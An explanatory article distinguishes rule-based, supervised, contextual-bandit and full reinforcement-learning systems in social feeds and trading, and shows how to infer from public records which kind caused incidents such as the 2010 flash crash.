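# Incidents wrongly attributed to reinforcement learning: what the systems actually were

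## Rules, supervised ranking, contextual bandits and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which software tries out actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL failure in a boat-racing game, where the boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track because its reward did not match the designers' goal of winning the race. Commentators often give the same explanation when a social media feed spreads outrage or a trading program loses a large sum. In many of those cases, the feed sorted posts by predicted clicks or the trading program followed instructions a person had written, and nothing in the system had learned from a reward.

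The accounts tend to be vaguer than people remember. Computing's *Social media* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his BBC Reith Lectures, described a social media algorithm that modifies the user's mind "in order to maximise its own reward". The quoted remark uses the vocabulary of RL but does not name it. A Future of Life Institute article about autonomous trading agents includes the case of Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, but attributes the loss to testing software that went live by mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 28*, on the sudden fall in US share prices in May 2010, refers only to an "AI system".

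Most of the disputed cases involve recommenders, the programs that choose what a person sees next on a feed or video site. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that large recommenders work in two main stages. Candidate generation quickly and roughly narrows a huge number of items to a few hundred, and ranking then orders these with a slower, more accurate model. The stages can use different techniques, so a label such as "reinforcement learning" may fit only one of them. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a YouTube system published in 2019 in which a reinforcement learning policy nominated some of the candidate videos, and a separate model scored the pooled list and built the page.

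Suppose the ranking stage has two posts left and one free slot. A reader who sees post A clicks on it with probability 0.10 and makes an average of 0.20 further clicks later. A reader who sees post B clicks on it with probability 0.06 but makes an average of 0.40 further clicks later. (A might be a striking photograph with no follow-up, and B the first part of a series. These click rates are high, since Narayanan's essay puts engagement below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.) The system chooses between A and B using its policy, which is a rule, learned or written, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. This section describes four ways to get a policy.

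### Rule-based systems

A rule-based system follows instructions and thresholds that people wrote. It has no model fitted to data and no training step that could maximise anything. The simplest feed of this kind puts the newest post first. If B went up five minutes after A, the feed puts B first, regardless of the click figures.

Rules can be much more elaborate. In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains. Each item's priority rose with a weight for the type of item and with an affinity score, which represented how much the user wanted to hear from the poster. The priority fell as the item aged. Engineers wrote the affinity formula by hand, using factors such as whether the user had recently interacted with the poster. They also chose the type weights, giving photos more weight than text. The feed differed between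 users and changed with each user's habits, without any machine learning.

Neither personalisation nor the word "prediction" therefore proves that a system learned. Narayanan reasonably calls the affinity score Facebook's prediction of what the user wanted, but the score came from a formula written by an engineer.

### Supervised ranking

Supervised ranking orders items with a model trained to predict logged outcomes, such as the probability of a click. People decide which outcomes to log and what information the model receives. Training fits the model's parameters. A University of Illinois lecture from spring 2026 sets out the general scheme: the algorithm gets a set of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each pairing a description with a label, and looks for a function f whose output f(x) matches the label y. In a click model, x describes the user, the post and the moment, and y is 1 if the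 user clicked and 0 if not. One common measure of the mismatch, or loss, is the mean squared error:

L(f) = (1/n) × [(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)²]

Training minimizes L. If the log holds 1,000 showings of post A to similar users, and 100 of them led to a click, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.10, the observed click rate. The lecture's version for categorical labels picks the f that makes the logged labels most probable, which also gives 0.10 here.

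Platforms usually predict several outcomes and then have to combine them. The technical notes *RL Techniques for Value Modeling in Search and Recommendation Ranking* write the usual arrangement as a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a prediction of an outcome, such as a click or a share, and each w is a hand-set weight, which staff chose and which training the predictors does not change. The weights determine how much a share counts relative to a click. The ranker then makes a greedy choice, taking the item with the highest immediate score without experimenting or accounting for later steps. If clicks are the only outcome, the reader gets post A because 0.10 is higher than 0.06.

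People describe this arrangement as "maximising clicks", which is loosely true, though the maximising happens in the sort, after training has finished. Training compares versions of f against one fixed log and keeps the one with the smallest errors, so no version can improve its result by changing what users do next. The later clicks, 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B, do not enter the calculation unless somebody makes them a label.

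Companies that want people to come back next month rank by what they click on today because, according to Narayanan, there is no good way to measure how one choice of post affects a long-term goal, whereas every post shown produces immediate evidence of whether the user engaged with it. Developers use engagement as a proxy and know its limits. *Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Jeunen, Mykhaylov and colleagues, 2019) traces traditional recommendation methods to supervised learning and notes that they work from "organic" behaviour, meaning people's unprompted interactions with items. These methods generally leave out bandit feedback, the record of how people responded to what the system showed them.

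A ranker that refits its click model every few minutes on fresh data is doing online training, but it is still a supervised ranker. What it shows users affects the data it later learns from, and Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* argues that such feedback loops turn ordinary machine learning into RL.

### Contextual bandits

Greedy choice can fail even when a company cares only about the next click. Suppose the model estimates B's click probability at 0.06 when it is actually 0.12. The ranker keeps showing A, so the log gains no new data on B and the error can last indefinitely.

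A contextual bandit is a learner designed for this problem. It chooses an action from the current context, receives the reward of that action only, and experiments deliberately. (The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose payout a gambler can discover only by playing.) People write the reward, the set of permitted actions and the method of experimenting. The data then fit either an estimate of each action's reward or the policy itself, and training maximises the expected reward of a single step:

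V(π) = E[r(x, a)], with a drawn from π(a | x)

Here π is the policy, x the context, a the action and r the reward. V is the average reward over the contexts that occur and the actions the policy chooses in them.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a contextual bandit as a problem in which the learner's actions affect the reward but not the next context, which is also independent of the previous context. The learner's estimates still improve with experience. In the overview's example, online advertising, the reward depends on both the advertisement and the page around it, but the choice of advertisement does not influence which page comes next. That assumption is probably harmless for a weekly email digest but doubtful for a continuous video feed, where one clip affects the viewer's mood for the next.

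Exploration means deliberately showing some options that do not currently have the best rating, in order to learn about them. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, the system makes the greedy choice most of the time and a random one in a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 10% and the random choice is split evenly between the two posts, A gets 95% of the showings and B gets 5%. Over 1,000 showings, the system can expect 950 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.06 = 98 clicks, against 100 if it always showed A. It loses two clicks but gains 50 new observations of B, enough over time to reveal a badly wrong estimate.

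A well-built bandit also stores the 0.95 or 0.05 with each showing. This number is the propensity, which Rawat defines as the probability that the policy generating the data assigned to the action it took. Later learning can use it to correct for the log having nineteen times as many showings of A as of B.

If 0.10 and 0.06 are the true rates, however, the bandit never settles permanently on B. More exploration makes both estimates more accurate but does not change their order. B's advantage is in the later clicks, which the reward for this choice does not include.

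Contextual bandits are close to supervised ranking, because a bandit's reward estimates often come from an ordinary supervised model. Yan, in *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search*, describes how Netflix approached the choice of artwork for its shows in the late 2010s. Netflix presented several models, from a greedy policy on top of supervised regression to epsilon-greedy and more refined exploration methods, but did not specify which ran in production. The designs differ in whether and how they explore. Many feeds mix accounts and topics so that one account does not fill the screen, but this variety alone is not exploration, because a rule can produce it without any system learning from the result.

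### Full reinforcement learning

Full reinforcement learning (full RL) drops the assumption that actions leave the next situation unchanged. The learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state that may depend on what it did. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards of the whole sequence:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

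The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts about 0.35 times as much, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. A γ closer to 1 gives a longer effective horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ at 0, only the first reward, r₁, counts, so the objective is the same as the bandit's.

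In reinforcement learning, people still specify the reward, the discount factor γ, the permitted actions and the description of the state. An algorithm then learns the policy from data, in many cases by estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, a widely used method, does this from records that each contain a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. For each record, it adds the observed reward to γ times its current estimate of the best return available from the next state, then moves Q(s, a) a little way towards that sum. Over many records, these updates carry the effect of a late reward back, step by step, to the estimate for the early action that led to it.

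In the two-post example, let the further clicks stand for the value of the next state, one step on. With γ at 0.9 the sums are:

post A: 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28

post B: 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.42

Full RL picks B because of its discount factor, γ, which people chose. The two posts tie when γ is 0.2, and below that the same algorithm with the same data picks A, as the greedy ranker does.

The calculation is also the same whatever the source of the 0.40. B may start a series that the reader is glad to have found, or it may leave the reader anxious and refreshing the page. The resulting clicks count equally, so a policy that maximises the return will favour whichever posts bring readers into states where they click more. A supervised ranker may also show the harmful post if people click on it immediately, but its training gives no credit for the post's later effects on the reader.

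Engineers can check whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. Rawat describes a tool in Horizon, Facebook's platform for building RL systems, that runs two tests on the logs before anyone trains a policy. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem isn't sequential and a supervised score will work as well. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, the problem can be treated as a bandit problem. Even where RL fits, companies seem to have used it sparingly. Rawat finds that field applications outside game engines, robotics and language model training are rare, and that few are adequately documented. In most of the confirmed ones, RL handles one narrow component of a larger system that was already running. A claim that an ordinary feed used RL therefore needs evidence.

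### What depends on the label

How a system is labelled determines whether its incidents count as evidence about RL. Russell's argument about feeds is a good test. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage from his book *Human Compatible* in which he says that feeds typically maximise the probability of a click, and that the way to do this is to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. A greedy supervised ranker does maximise the probability of a click, but a system gains from changing a user only if its training credits the post it shows now with the user's later clicks. Full RL does that by design. For a supervised ranker, one would have to show that repeated retraining has the same effect.

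The post's author accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell says, but doubted that existing ones did. The author thought any gain from changing people would be too small to detect amid the noise and the much easier gain from showing them what they already like. A commenter replied that Facebook had described in 2018 using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q values above, for its notifications. The commenter took this as a sign of at least some short-term planning and became more worried, but conceded that a bandit might have worked as well. The example was relevant because the dispute depends on how far ahead the system plans.

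A feed can do harm even if its ranker was trained by supervised learning. When such a ranker spreads outrage, its failure is good evidence of the danger of using clicks as a stand-in for what people value, but weak evidence that reward-maximising policies learn to manipulate their environment. An incident caused by fixed rules is no evidence for that second claim.

Which fix would work also depends on the kind of system. Suppose the platform concludes that B is the better post for its readers and wants the system to show it.

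| Kind of system | What the data fit | What training maximises | A change that gets B shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Nothing | Nothing | Rewrite the rule |
| Supervised ranking | Predictions of logged outcomes | Accuracy on the log | Predict later clicks as well, with a hand-set weight above 0.2 |
| Contextual bandit | Reward estimates or a policy | Expected reward of one step | Count later clicks in the reward |
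| Full RL | A policy, often through estimated returns | Expected discounted return | None needed at γ = 0.9; raise γ if it is below 0.2 |

A remedy for one kind of system can be meaningless for another. A newest-first feed has no reward to correct, and a greedy click ranker has no horizon to shorten. Raising a bandit's exploration rate would show B more often, but only at random.

If staff add a prediction of later clicks to the supervised ranker and give it a weight of 0.9, it scores A at 0.28 and B at 0.42, the same as full RL. The two systems still differ in what they estimate. The supervised model predicts the later clicks that followed under the old ranking, while full RL estimates what would follow under the policy it is learning. An outside investigator looking at post B on the screen could not tell which system had put it there.

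## How to tell from public records which kind of system was running

People see only the result on their screens, so an investigator has to work from records: published code, papers by a company's engineers, regulators' orders, court exhibits, job adverts and news stories. Five questions help sort through them.

1. Did any part of the system learn from data?
2. Was the training target a logged outcome or a sum of future rewards?
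3. Did the system randomise some of its choices and log the propensities?
4. Did training credit later outcomes to earlier actions?
5. Which component does the source describe, and at which date?

If nothing in the system learned from data, it was rule-based. If something did learn, a logged outcome used as the training target points to supervised ranking. Deliberate randomisation with a reward for a single step points to a contextual bandit, and credit for later outcomes points to full RL. In every case, the last step is to check that these findings all concern the same component at the time of the incident, because otherwise they can't identify the system involved.

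### What each kind of record is worth

| Record, strongest first | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering paper with a live test | Training target, reward, discount factor, logging | Covers one component at one time |
| Published code | The predictions and how the system combines them | May omit training, settings or switches |
| Regulator's order, court exhibit or leaked document | Which component was live, and when | Often loose about technique |
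| Company post or executive's statement | The company's plans | May run ahead of what users actually get |
| Press account | What happened, to whom and when | Technique usually second-hand |
| Job advert | Skills the company wanted | No evidence that anything ran |

Engineering papers are the first records to check because companies are fairly candid in them. Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, notes that most major platforms discuss their recommendation algorithms openly at academic and industry conferences. They disclose far less about effects. In 2023 he knew of only two studies that major platforms had published on how their algorithms affected users. Papers are good evidence of a system's class but poor evidence of harm, while press accounts are usually the reverse. Sometimes an investigator has to combine sources. Narayanan pieced together Facebook's 2018 ranking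 formula from the company's general descriptions and details in documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen.

A paper counts as evidence here only if the system it describes actually ran in production. Rawat looks for what the learner controlled, how it was deployed, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how the company measured its effects. Few papers pass, because many labeled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. In one of Rawat's examples, a paper on ad bidding, the researchers say the system was deployed in industry but give results only for logged data.

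Job adverts are the weakest evidence, though people often quote them. An advert for a reinforcement learning engineer shows only that the company wanted to hire one. The project may have failed, or it may have involved warehouse stock rather than the feed.

### Did any part of the system learn from data?

Code is the most direct evidence. It can contain constants that an engineer typed into a formula, which are rules, or a file of learned parameters, which proves that the system was trained. X (2026), formerly Twitter, included a small pre-trained version of its recommendation model, an archive of about 3 GB, when it updated the public code of its For You feed in May 2026. Without code, a paper or a regulator's order is usually enough, because a plain description of the system is sufficient to tell which kind it was.

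The phrase "self-learning" in a public record suggests that a system kept changing as it received new data, but it doesn't identify the learning method. The phrase appears in accounts of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used a "self-learning" algorithm to classify benefit claims. The algorithm learned which claims were most likely to be false, and officials then examined those claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines self-learning algorithms as ones that learn from experience and change how they work without a person programming each change. A spam filter that retrains every night on newly reported messages fits that definition without using reinforcement learning.

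An Amnesty article from the same month, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), comes closer to the language of RL. It describes an algorithm that "adapted over time based on experience" and a discriminatory loop in which the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Both descriptions fit a supervised risk score inside a feedback loop, and neither mentions a reward or calls the system reinforcement learning. Supervised learning is the best reading, but confidence is moderate because these accounts do not specify the labels used in training.

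### Was the training target a logged outcome or a sum of future rewards?

The phrase "optimises engagement", like "maximising clicks", describes how a system sorts items, so it is not evidence of how the system was trained. People use it even when they know that a system is supervised. Narayanan, for example, writes that YouTube "optimizes for" expected watch time, and in the same sentence defines this as how long the algorithm predicts that a person will watch.

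*The Case for RL-Aligned Ranking in RecSys*, an essay from a newsletter for recommender engineers, is useful here because its author wants the industry to adopt RL and so describes exactly what is missing. In the usual ranker the predictions may include a return the next day, but no step trains the model to make their weighted sum large. The author proposes adding one, with a loss for each item i of

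L(i) = −ρᵢ × rᵢ

Here r is the value of what the user actually did with the item, by the engineers' own weights. The ratio ρ is the probability that the new model would rank the item first, divided by the probability that the old one would. Reducing L makes the model more likely to put an item first if that item earned a high value. (As written, the reward covers one item at a time, so the result would be closer to a contextual bandit than to full RL.)

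The proposal also shows that published code may not reveal how a model was trained. Only the loss would change, and the finished model would still output probabilities for the system to weight, add and sort. An investigator who had only the code for scoring posts could not see the difference, and would need the training code or a description of training by someone who worked on it. X's description of its For You feed is useful here because it includes both the weighted sum and the fact that the model predicts engagement probabilities.

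Even the word "reward" does not show that a system used RL. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's recommendations, describes "downstream rewards" computed from what users do shortly after an interaction. These rewards serve as labels that stand in for long-term retention, which is slow to appear and hard to attribute to any one recommendation. A model that only learns to predict such a label is a supervised model, even if the label is called a reward.

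### Did the system randomise some of its choices and log the propensities?

Engineering papers are almost the only public source on which kind of system was running, since few outsiders would think to ask. For example, *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Pinterest's home feed that sets aside 1.25% of requests for exploration. For each one, the system picks at random from 49 possible actions, so every action has a propensity of 1/49, or about 2%. The log stores the action, its propensity and what the user did next.

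Ordinary product testing also involves randomness. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a feed and compares the results. Both versions may be supervised rankers, and staff, rather than the system, learn from the test. Randomisation counts as exploration only when it feeds the training data.

A system may have used RL even if its logs don't record propensities (the probability of choosing each action). In Rawat's detailed account of YouTube's 2019 system, the engineers had to estimate the propensities because some of the recommenders that produced the log made no random choices or were outside YouTube's control. Rawat's later summary says that YouTube logs the probability of every recommendation. The two passages conflict, so anyone relying on this detail should check the original paper.

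"Learns in real time" can also mislead, because readers tend to picture a system experimenting on people as they scroll. The phrase usually refers to online training, which supervised rankers also use. The technical meaning of "online" adds to the confusion. Rawat explains that in "online" RL the learner collects new data through its own actions, at whatever speed, while in "offline" RL it works from a fixed log. A policy can therefore be trained with RL and never change after release.

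### Did training credit later outcomes to earlier actions?

The clearest sign of reinforcement learning is a discount factor above zero in a paper or settings file. The log format is also evidence. A plain click log ends with the click, but according to Rawat, each record in Facebook's Horizon platform holds the state, the action and its propensity, as well as the next state, the next action and the time between the two decisions. A company has little reason to join records this way unless it wants to learn from sequences.

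A stated long-term goal is weaker evidence. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) presents a system that combines short-term predictions to improve long-term user satisfaction. Its conclusion lists as future work temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of one step from the estimated value of the next. That rules out one method of assigning credit but leaves others open, such as adding up the rewards logged after each choice. The investigator would need the paper's definition of the training target to decide.

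Claims that an algorithm "discovered" or "learned" something about people are the most misleading, because they suggest that it tried things and noticed the consequences. In January 2026 the researcher Gregor Wiedemann commented on X's newly released code in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. He said it is enough for Elon Musk that "his AI has learned that anger keeps people on the platform". Wiedemann does not mention reinforcement learning, and he describes a simpler mechanism, in which the model learned that posts with many likes, replies and reposts may interest other people too. The list of predicted outcomes that X published in May 2026 supports this simpler account, because its fifteen entries include replying, lingering on a post and blocking its author, but not a later visit to the platform.

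Narayanan describes a similar case in online advertising, where pictures of earwax and toenail fungus are common. Hardly anybody clicks on advertisements, so a revolting one ranks as a success by click rate if even 0.1% of people click on it. A program that ranks ads this way can favor such pictures without any system having discovered that disgust attracts people.

### Which component does the source describe, and at which date?

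A source can be accurate about one part of a system and irrelevant to the incident. YouTube's 2019 paper describes RL only in candidate generation, so it cannot show that RL decided the order of videos on anyone's page. Press accounts sometimes distinguish these parts well. In October 2026 Musk described one new model that predicts how long people view a post and another that finds posts they read to the end. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* assigns the first to ranking and the second to retrieval, another name for candidate generation. It adds that his announcement does not establish whether all users had the changes.

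Published code goes out of date quickly. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already revised the file once. In January 2026 Social Media Today complained that X had not kept its promise to update the published code. By then Musk was saying that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November. The 2023 files are therefore nearly useless as evidence about an incident in December 2025, though they are good evidence about the system Twitter ran in 2023.

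Even current code can differ from what users get. Leibniz-HBI pointed out that the January release lacked the training data, the final model and, apparently, the weights. Late in 2026, Mick, a user who reads every release, found a new penalty for posts that fish for replies but could not find the last switch that turns it on (*X AI Algorithm Update*). Mick reasonably guessed that the penalty was live, but an incident report should record this as a guess.

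Regulators' orders and court exhibits are the most useful records. An internal memo in evidence may include a date, an author and the name of a component, which can connect a technical paper to the feed that a particular person saw. The memo's terminology is less reliable, as the Dutch case shows.

### Borderline designs

Some systems give mixed answers, and four designs cause most of the trouble.

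**A supervised model can predict a later outcome**, such as how many of the next seven days a user will come back if shown a given post. This is still supervised ranking, even though the label arrives days later, because the model learns to match a number in the log. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that forecasts on how many of the next 60 days a user will return to listen to an item. Its designers derived it by simplifying a general RL model until they had something they could predict, but the running system makes forecasts.

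Unlike a click model, the design gives an item credit for what follows it, so the verdict should state the length of the horizon. It is still supervised learning because its labels come from what happened under the old recommendations. It would become full RL if training estimated the return under the policy being learned, for instance by building each target from the model's own estimate for the next state.

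Zhou and colleagues call the Pinterest system with the 49 actions an RL framework, but they set its discount factor, γ, to 0. For each request, a ranker predicts several outcomes for around 2,000 candidate posts, and a second model chooses the weights for two of those outcomes: saving a post, and seeing posts related to it. Each weight can take seven values, which gives the 49 actions. They also describe the design as "one-step RL" and as a contextual bandit, and they acknowledge that it does not explicitly capture future engagement or retention.

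By the definitions used here, the system is a contextual bandit because it randomises its actions and uses predicted rewards to choose among them. An investigator who saw only the loss could mistake it for supervised learning, because the model learns by reducing the squared error between predicted and observed rewards, as a click model might.

Its influence is also modest. In one live comparison, saves rose by 0.12% with the learned weights and fell by 0.24% when the team gave everyone fixed weights with the same averages. Choosing weights for each person seems to have helped, but the ranker underneath still produced every prediction.

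Meta's system for bidding on behalf of advertisers, which Rawat describes from a 2023 paper, used RL trained only on logs. The data covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns, or 1.2 billion one-minute steps. A half-trained bidder can lose millions of dollars within hours, so Meta did not let the learner experiment live. It added a little random noise to its existing controller's bids for two weeks and trained the learner on the resulting log. The discount factor was 0.9998 per step, so the learner effectively looked about 5,000 minutes, or three and a half days, ahead.

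This was full RL, although the bidder did not learn while it was running. Meta deployed the existing controller, a formula with a couple of dozen numbers, after RL had chosen better values for them. Meta did not deploy the neural networks used in training. Someone reading only the live code would find a formula with constants and conclude that the system was rule-based. If such a bidder performed badly one afternoon, RL might explain why its constants were bad, but it would not explain a change in the bidder's behaviour during that afternoon.

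Some recommenders use RL only to tune the weights over supervised predictions. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes one with a longer horizon than Pinterest's. In a short-video app, one model predicts various user behaviours and a formula combines the predictions into a score. A policy trained on logs picks the formula's weights to maximise the reward accumulated over a session. The predictions are supervised and the choice of weights is full RL, so a single label for the whole recommender would be wrong.

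In this arrangement, RL only sets the weights used to combine the predictions. It can change how much a like counts relative to a minute of viewing, but it cannot favour a post for a quality that none of the predictors measures. If post A has a higher prediction than post B for every outcome, no weighted sum with positive weights will rank B above A. An incident caused by a bad prediction would originate in the supervised part of the system.

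### Writing the verdict

A verdict needs five entries: component, date, class, confidence and source. Confidence is high when a technical document gives the component's training target and another record shows that the component was in use at the time of the incident. It is medium when the technical evidence is sound but comes from a different date or leaves a question unanswered, and low when the class is inferred from press accounts or what similar companies do.

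"Cannot be determined" is the right class when the records fit more than one class and none of them describes training. If Musk's phrase "purely AI" were the only evidence about X, X's system would belong in this class. So would a system known only from a description of a component written years before the incident, if the company is known to have rebuilt that component since. RL is rare in the field, which is a reason to doubt an unsupported claim of RL, but this doesn't show what a particular company was running. A partial answer, such as "learned from data, method unknown", is sometimes possible and is better than a guess.

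In an invented example, a newspaper reports in May 2025 that the "self-learning AI" of a video app called Lanternfish showed dieting videos to a 14-year-old girl throughout March, after it had "discovered" that she would keep watching. A November 2024 paper by the company's engineers describes a ranker that predicts watch time and whether the viewer will return within seven days, with weights set by staff. A regulator's order from August 2025 reproduces an internal memo showing that this ranker served all users in March. In April 2025, the company advertised for a reinforcement learning engineer to work on candidate generation.

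| Component | Date | Class | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | March 2025 | Supervised ranking, seven-day horizon | High | Engineering paper for the method, regulator's order for the date |
| Candidate generation | March 2025 | Cannot be determined | None | Job advert only |

The job advert might mean that Lanternfish was about to try RL in candidate generation, or that it already had a system and needed someone to maintain it. The newspaper wrote "self-learning AI", so anyone citing the story should quote those words and not report it as a claim about reinforcement learning.

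## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: trading failures caused by fixed rules

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what became known as the flash crash. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent the stock market a flood of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million. Both events have since appeared in collections of AI failures. The main program in each followed instructions that people had written, and US regulators published enough detail to reconstruct those instructions step by step.

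### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The main source on the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share markets. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company sold the futures to hedge its shares, since a gain on the futures would offset a loss on the shares. The regulators did not name the company, but Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) and other press accounts identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial.

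A seller of that size can hand the job to an intermediary, enter the orders by hand, or use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and feeds them into the market. Such a program can take account of price, time and volume. Waddell & Reed chose one that used volume alone. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". As a formula:

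q(t) = 0.09 × V(t − 1)

Here q is the number of contracts to sell in the current minute and V is the market's volume in the previous minute. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next was 1,800, rising to 7,200 if it traded 80,000. The formula had no term for price or time, so it would not have slowed the selling after a 10% fall or spread the order over the afternoon.

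By the regulators' figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute. Prices were rising quickly during those six minutes, so the firm sold more than half of its contracts after the market had hit bottom. In an earlier large sale, the same firm had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, or fewer than 250 a minute.

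The program's own sales were part of the market's volume, which created a loop, though a weak one. Suppose everybody else trades 50,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. If the count includes the program's sales, the program settles at about 4,950 contracts a minute instead of 4,500. For a dangerous acceleration, other traders have to react. Suppose that whoever buys from the program sells the contract on, and that each contract leads in this way to k further trades within the minute. The program then settles at

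q = 0.09 × 50,000 / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

With k at 5, sales reach about 9,800 contracts a minute, nearly double. Once k is a little above 10, sales have no stable level and keep growing until the order is complete. The figures of 50,000 and k are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any market. A rule that sells a fixed share of volume is harmless on its own, but its sales can keep growing if other traders respond by trading heavily among themselves.

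### The other traders' response

According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, other traders did respond in that way. Investors had been nervous all day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade many contracts but hold few for long, probably bought the program's first batches and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., they sold about 2,000 of these and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, and the price fell by about 3%.

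High-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, this burst of trading called for faster selling. But there were hardly any buyers left, and the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

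Another fixed rule ended the fall. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that stopped trading for five seconds if a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the E-mini price by more than six index points. The safeguard took effect at 2:45:28. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose.

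Individual shares had a second crisis at about the same time. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused trading when prices moved past pre-defined thresholds, leaving staff to decide whether to resume. Some feared that the prices were errors, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Much of the day's strangest trading came after these automatic pauses and the decisions not to resume. Sell orders for some shares met only stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the real market that firms post to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

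### The dispute over the cause

The press quickly turned the regulators' account into a story about one program. The headline of MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) is typical. Officials were more careful. According to the report's title page, the two commissions took no view of their staffs' findings, and CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

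The finance professor Jayanth Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, disputed the report's central claim. Varma read the report as saying that the trouble began when the program had sold only about 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million, and argued that the market must have absorbed sales of that size before. This objection is probably too strong, because 3,300 is the number of contracts the high-frequency traders were holding, and other buyers were also taking contracts from the program.

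Varma had a better objection to the regulators' claim that the program's sales led high-frequency traders to trade more and that the extra volume made the program sell faster. He called this "pure speculation" and wanted a simulation or some other sound method to demonstrate it. The 9% rule is enough to show that extra volume made the program sell faster. But how much extra trading each sale set off, the k in the example above, is an empirical question, and the regulators gave no estimate of it.

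Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each account. They identified intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold on the first three days without building up large positions, and grouped the most active of these separately as high-frequency traders. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the change in price. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same as on the previous days for high-frequency traders but changed for the slower intermediaries.

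According to the study, the market could not cope because these intermediaries' combined holdings never went above 6,000 contracts in the four days, while one seller was trying to sell 75,000. An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two versions are compatible, because a trading pattern that is harmless on a quiet day can add to a fall when somebody is selling on that scale. Neither version is independent support for the regulators' account of the E-mini market, which drew partly on a preliminary version of the same research.

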